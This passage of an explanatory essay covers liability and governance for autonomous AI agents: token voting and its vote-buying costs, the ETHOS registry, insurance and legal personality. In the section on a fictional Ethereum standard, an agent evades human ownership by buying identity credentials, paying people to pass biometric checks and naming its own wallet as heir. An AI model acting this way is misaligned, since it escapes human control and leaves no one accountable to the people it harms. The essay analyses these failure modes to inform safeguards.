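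Wire fraud requires a false statement that matters to the victim's decision or, in this case, to what the computer system that passed on the bots' transactions did. The judge found that putting a transaction in Ethereum's public queue is not a promise to complete it. The brothers had also submitted false data, but the system hadn't checked it, so it didn't affect what the system did. She noted that Ethereum has no terms of use. The network's own penalty was about 1 ether, which was trivial compared with $25 million.

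The case involved bots making a particular kind of trade, and another court might treat a false description of a translation service differently. A marketplace could reduce this uncertainty by publishing terms that state which messages between agents count as promises. The terms could, for example, bind a seller to the languages and quality checks listed in its Agent Card.

### How token holders change the rules

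Someone has to be able to change such terms. In a decentralised organisation, members often do this by voting, with one vote per token. They can vote directly or delegate their votes to someone else. If a proposal passes, a smart contract may carry it out automatically.

Allen and colleagues list the main weaknesses: people can buy votes, delegation gives more power to those who are already prominent or wealthy, and low turnout lets a minority take control. A simple majority needs just over half of the tokens used to vote. If an organisation has 100 million tokens and 10% of them are used to vote, 5,000,001 tokens, or just over 5% of the total, are enough for a majority.

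The price of control depends on how everyone else votes. Suppose holders of 6 million tokens oppose a proposal and holders of 4 million support it. An outsider who wants it to pass could buy just over 2 million tokens from people who weren't going to vote. At $0.10 a token, this would cost about $200,000.

Paying existing voters to change sides could be much cheaper. Each switched vote takes one from the opposition and adds one to the supporters, so the outsider needs just over 1 million. Someone with 1,000 tokens, worth $100, might sell their vote for $1, knowing that it will almost certainly not decide the result. If enough holders did the same, the outsider could win for about $1,000. The sellers would keep their tokens, although these might lose value if the new rule damaged the marketplace.

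Delegation saves small token holders from studying every proposal, but a delegate with 3 million of 100 million tokens has 30% of the votes when turnout is 10%. A minimum turnout would stop a tiny group from changing the rules. However, if the minimum were 15%, an urgent repair would fail at 10% turnout even if every voter supported it.

Quadratic voting is meant to limit the influence of wealth by giving each holder votes equal to the square root of their tokens. Someone with 10,000 tokens gets 100 votes instead of 10,000. But if they split the tokens evenly among 100 wallets, each wallet gets 10 votes, for a total of 1,000. The system therefore needs to check identities, and Allen and colleagues note that this conflicts with the privacy that blockchain communities value.

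An emergency council can act while the members are still voting, but if token holders elect the council, whoever controls the votes can eventually choose who sits on it too. Delaying rule changes helps against both problems. If every change took effect two weeks after the vote, importers and translators could withdraw their money before a hostile change applied to them.

Votes also have a limited effect on software outside the blockchain. Members can change the commission in a smart contract, but they can't make a translator replace a faulty model. Allen and colleagues describe this gap when discussing the use of such organisations to govern AI development. They add that unclear legal liability may discourage people from adopting collective governance.

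It would make little sense to hold someone with $100 of tokens responsible for the whole leaflet disaster. A delegate who could have blocked a dangerous rule, or a council member who ignored complaints, had much more control. The organisation could make claims against it simpler by registering as a company or association, with its own assets and named directors.

### ETHOS: a registry with risk tiers and insurance

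*Decentralized Governance of AI Agents* (Chaffer, von Goins and colleagues, 2024) proposes putting much of this regulation on a blockchain. Its framework, ETHOS, would start with a global agent registry. Each agent would have a digital identity that includes its audit results, performance data and risk tier.

| Tier | Examples | Oversight | Insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Warfare agents, mass surveillance | A complete ban | Not applicable |
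| High | Medical diagnosis, court decisions, financial management | Registration as a legal entity, frequent audits and continuous monitoring | Compulsory |
| Moderate | Workplace tools, education, customer service | Disclosure to users, privacy and bias checks, periodic audits | Compulsory |
| Minimal | Personal assistants, smart devices | Self-certification | Optional |

Outside services would report on the agents' performance, and validators would put down a stake and vote on whether the reports were accurate. Smart contracts would then move agents between tiers, withdraw certificates or impose penalties. Governments, developers, auditors, ethicists and users would set the rules by vote, and experts' votes could count for more in their own field. Independent verifiers would examine the records in a dispute, and a smart contract would carry out the decision.

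Developers and operators would answer for harm first. For highly autonomous agents, Chaffer and colleagues also discuss a limited legal status, similar to a company's, under which the agent itself could be liable. They present this as an idea for debate and acknowledge that it raises serious ethical problems.

The insurance proposal is sensible, because victims would have somebody to claim from and safer agents could pay lower premiums. The tiers fit the risks less well. Chaffer and colleagues' example for consumer insurance is a personal assistant that exceeds its limits and loses a large sum of money, but their framework puts personal assistants in the minimal tier, where insurance is optional. The same translation agent could also handle both a toy catalogue and a medicine leaflet, so it would be better to set the tier for each job.

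Chaffer and colleagues promise privacy, but they also want the blockchain to store each decision permanently, including raw inputs such as medical records. A proof that hides sensitive data is of little use if the same data is in a public record. To protect privacy, the framework would have to keep the data elsewhere and put only cryptographic hashes of it on the blockchain.

Enforcement also depends on people outside the system. A smart contract can cancel a certificate, but the agent will keep running if its host and customers ignore certificates. An owner who builds a banned agent is also unlikely to register it. Someone would have to decide who counts as an expert, and that choice could determine the result of a vote in advance.

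Chaffer and colleagues recognise some of these limits. They note that many agents don't fit neatly into one tier, that countries may not agree on common standards and that some parts of the design may be incompatible. They have not tested the design, and suggest pilot projects in industries such as finance.

### An agent whose owner has died

Even a perfect registry could list an owner who has died. Hu and Fangting explore this problem through a fictional Ethereum standard, ERC-42424, dated 20 February 2035. It requires every agent on a blockchain to have a designated heir, as well as either a human owner or a community that governs it. They developed the standard as a game in which one side wrote rules and the other attacked them, with language models helping to play both sides.

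In the story, an agent earns money and sends its owner the surplus. The owner dies, but the blockchain cannot detect this, and the agent keeps trading. Under the standard, a registry of deaths would let the heir claim the agent. If no heir came forward, verified humans would vote on a new owner. If too few voted, the agent would pass to a commons.

| Repair | Whom people would then have to trust | How an attacker could respond |
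|---|---|---|
| Transfer the agent when its owner dies | Whoever certifies deaths | Bribe them to declare a living owner dead, or to hide a real death |
| Require several certifiers with money at stake, a delay and a chance for the owner to object | The certifiers, and whoever checks that the owner is alive | Wait for a real death, or cause one |
| Accept only human owners and heirs | Whoever checks faces, identity papers or personal references | Buy a false identity, or pay someone to pass the check |

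The second row is the most disturbing. If a valuable agent automatically passes to an heir when its owner dies, the heir has a reason to want the owner dead. Ordinary inheritance creates the same motive, but here the transfer could happen without involving a court that might notice something suspicious.

In the last stage, the agent uses the rules itself by buying identity credentials, hiring people to pass biometric checks for it and naming a wallet it controls as heir. When the owner dies, the agent inherits itself, but the registry still lists a verified human owner. Hu and Fangting conclude that the game has no end, because each response is a stronger identity check that an agent may eventually learn to pass. Each check also brings back the kind of institution that the blockchain's designers wanted to avoid.

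This is a work of fiction, so it can show how a rule might fail but not how often. A simpler solution to part of the problem is to require the owner to renew the agent's key every day. Then nobody has to prove a death, and the heir can decide later whether to restart the agent. Daily renewal doesn't work for an agent that has its own money and a key that nobody else can use. The owner of such an agent could also ignore ERC-42424, since following such a standard is voluntary.

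Proof that an agent's named owner is human is weaker evidence of control than it seems. Someone might lend their identity to an agent for $50 and never look at the agent again. A better check would be to have the named owner do something that requires control, such as halting the agent for a minute every three months. The agent could still pay the owner to halt it, but a regulator would at least have found somebody able to stop it.

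### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Who would answer for harm | What has to work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory human owner | A named person | Identity checks, and real control over the agent | The owner may be dead, poor or only a front |
| Deposit | Whoever put up the money | Somebody who can judge claims and release it | Large claims may exceed it |
| Insurance | An insurer, up to a limit | Good data on how often agents cause harm | Many insured agents may fail together |
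| Legal personality | The agent, from its own assets | Courts that can reach those assets | The agent may have almost nothing |
| Duties on hosts and issuers | Companies that serve the agent | Companies within a regulator's reach | They may be unable to see what the agent does, or block too much |

Insurance usually ties up much less money than deposits. Suppose a marketplace has 1,000 translators, each with a 1% chance a year of making an error that costs $20,000. If each translator put down a deposit large enough to cover one error, the deposits would total $20 million. An insurer that charged each translator $300 a year would collect $300,000 and expect to pay out $200,000. But if a faulty update to a popular model caused 500 such errors in the same year, the claims would reach $10 million. The insurer would need large reserves or a limit on how many of its customers used the same model.

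Making an agent a legal person wouldn't give it money to pay damages. A patient who won $20,000 from an agent with $700 in its wallet would receive at most $700. Legal personality might leave victims worse off if it replaced the liability of the agent's developer or owner. Hu and Fangting note that an agent with legal personality could face taxes, lawsuits and bankruptcy, but could also inherit. A legislature that wanted to try legal personality should at least require insurance and keep a human sponsor liable.

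Hosts and issuers are easier to find. Hu and Fangting compare an ownerless agent to an invasive species that nobody can eradicate, so control has to happen at the borders. Websites can stop listing the agent, data services can refuse its requests, and stablecoin issuers can freeze its tokens. The EU already supervises some suppliers whose failure could affect many financial firms. In late 2025, European authorities designated 19 technology providers, including cloud companies, as critical under the Digital Operational Resilience Act. Wu considers it an open question whether AI model providers should join them. But the Act is about keeping services reliable, so it doesn't make a cloud company liable for its customers' agents.

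A legislature could give hosts a narrower duty. Before running a program that controls a wallet, a host would have to record the name of a responsible person. It would also have to act on a court order or a well-documented emergency notice, and would be liable only if it ignored one. Hosts wouldn't have to inspect every customer's data or judge every complaint. On a network of small computer owners, the duty would have to apply to whoever matches customers with machines, because few individual owners could carry out such checks.

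If a company or consortium ran the translation marketplace, its rules could require every seller of medical translations to name a responsible firm and carry insurance. If the marketplace admitted a seller without checking either, it would have to pay any claim over that seller's translations itself, which would give it a good reason to check. On a public blockchain with no administrator, nobody would have that duty. An importer that used such a marketplace for medicine leaflets would need its own insurance, and its insurer might well refuse to cover the leaflets.
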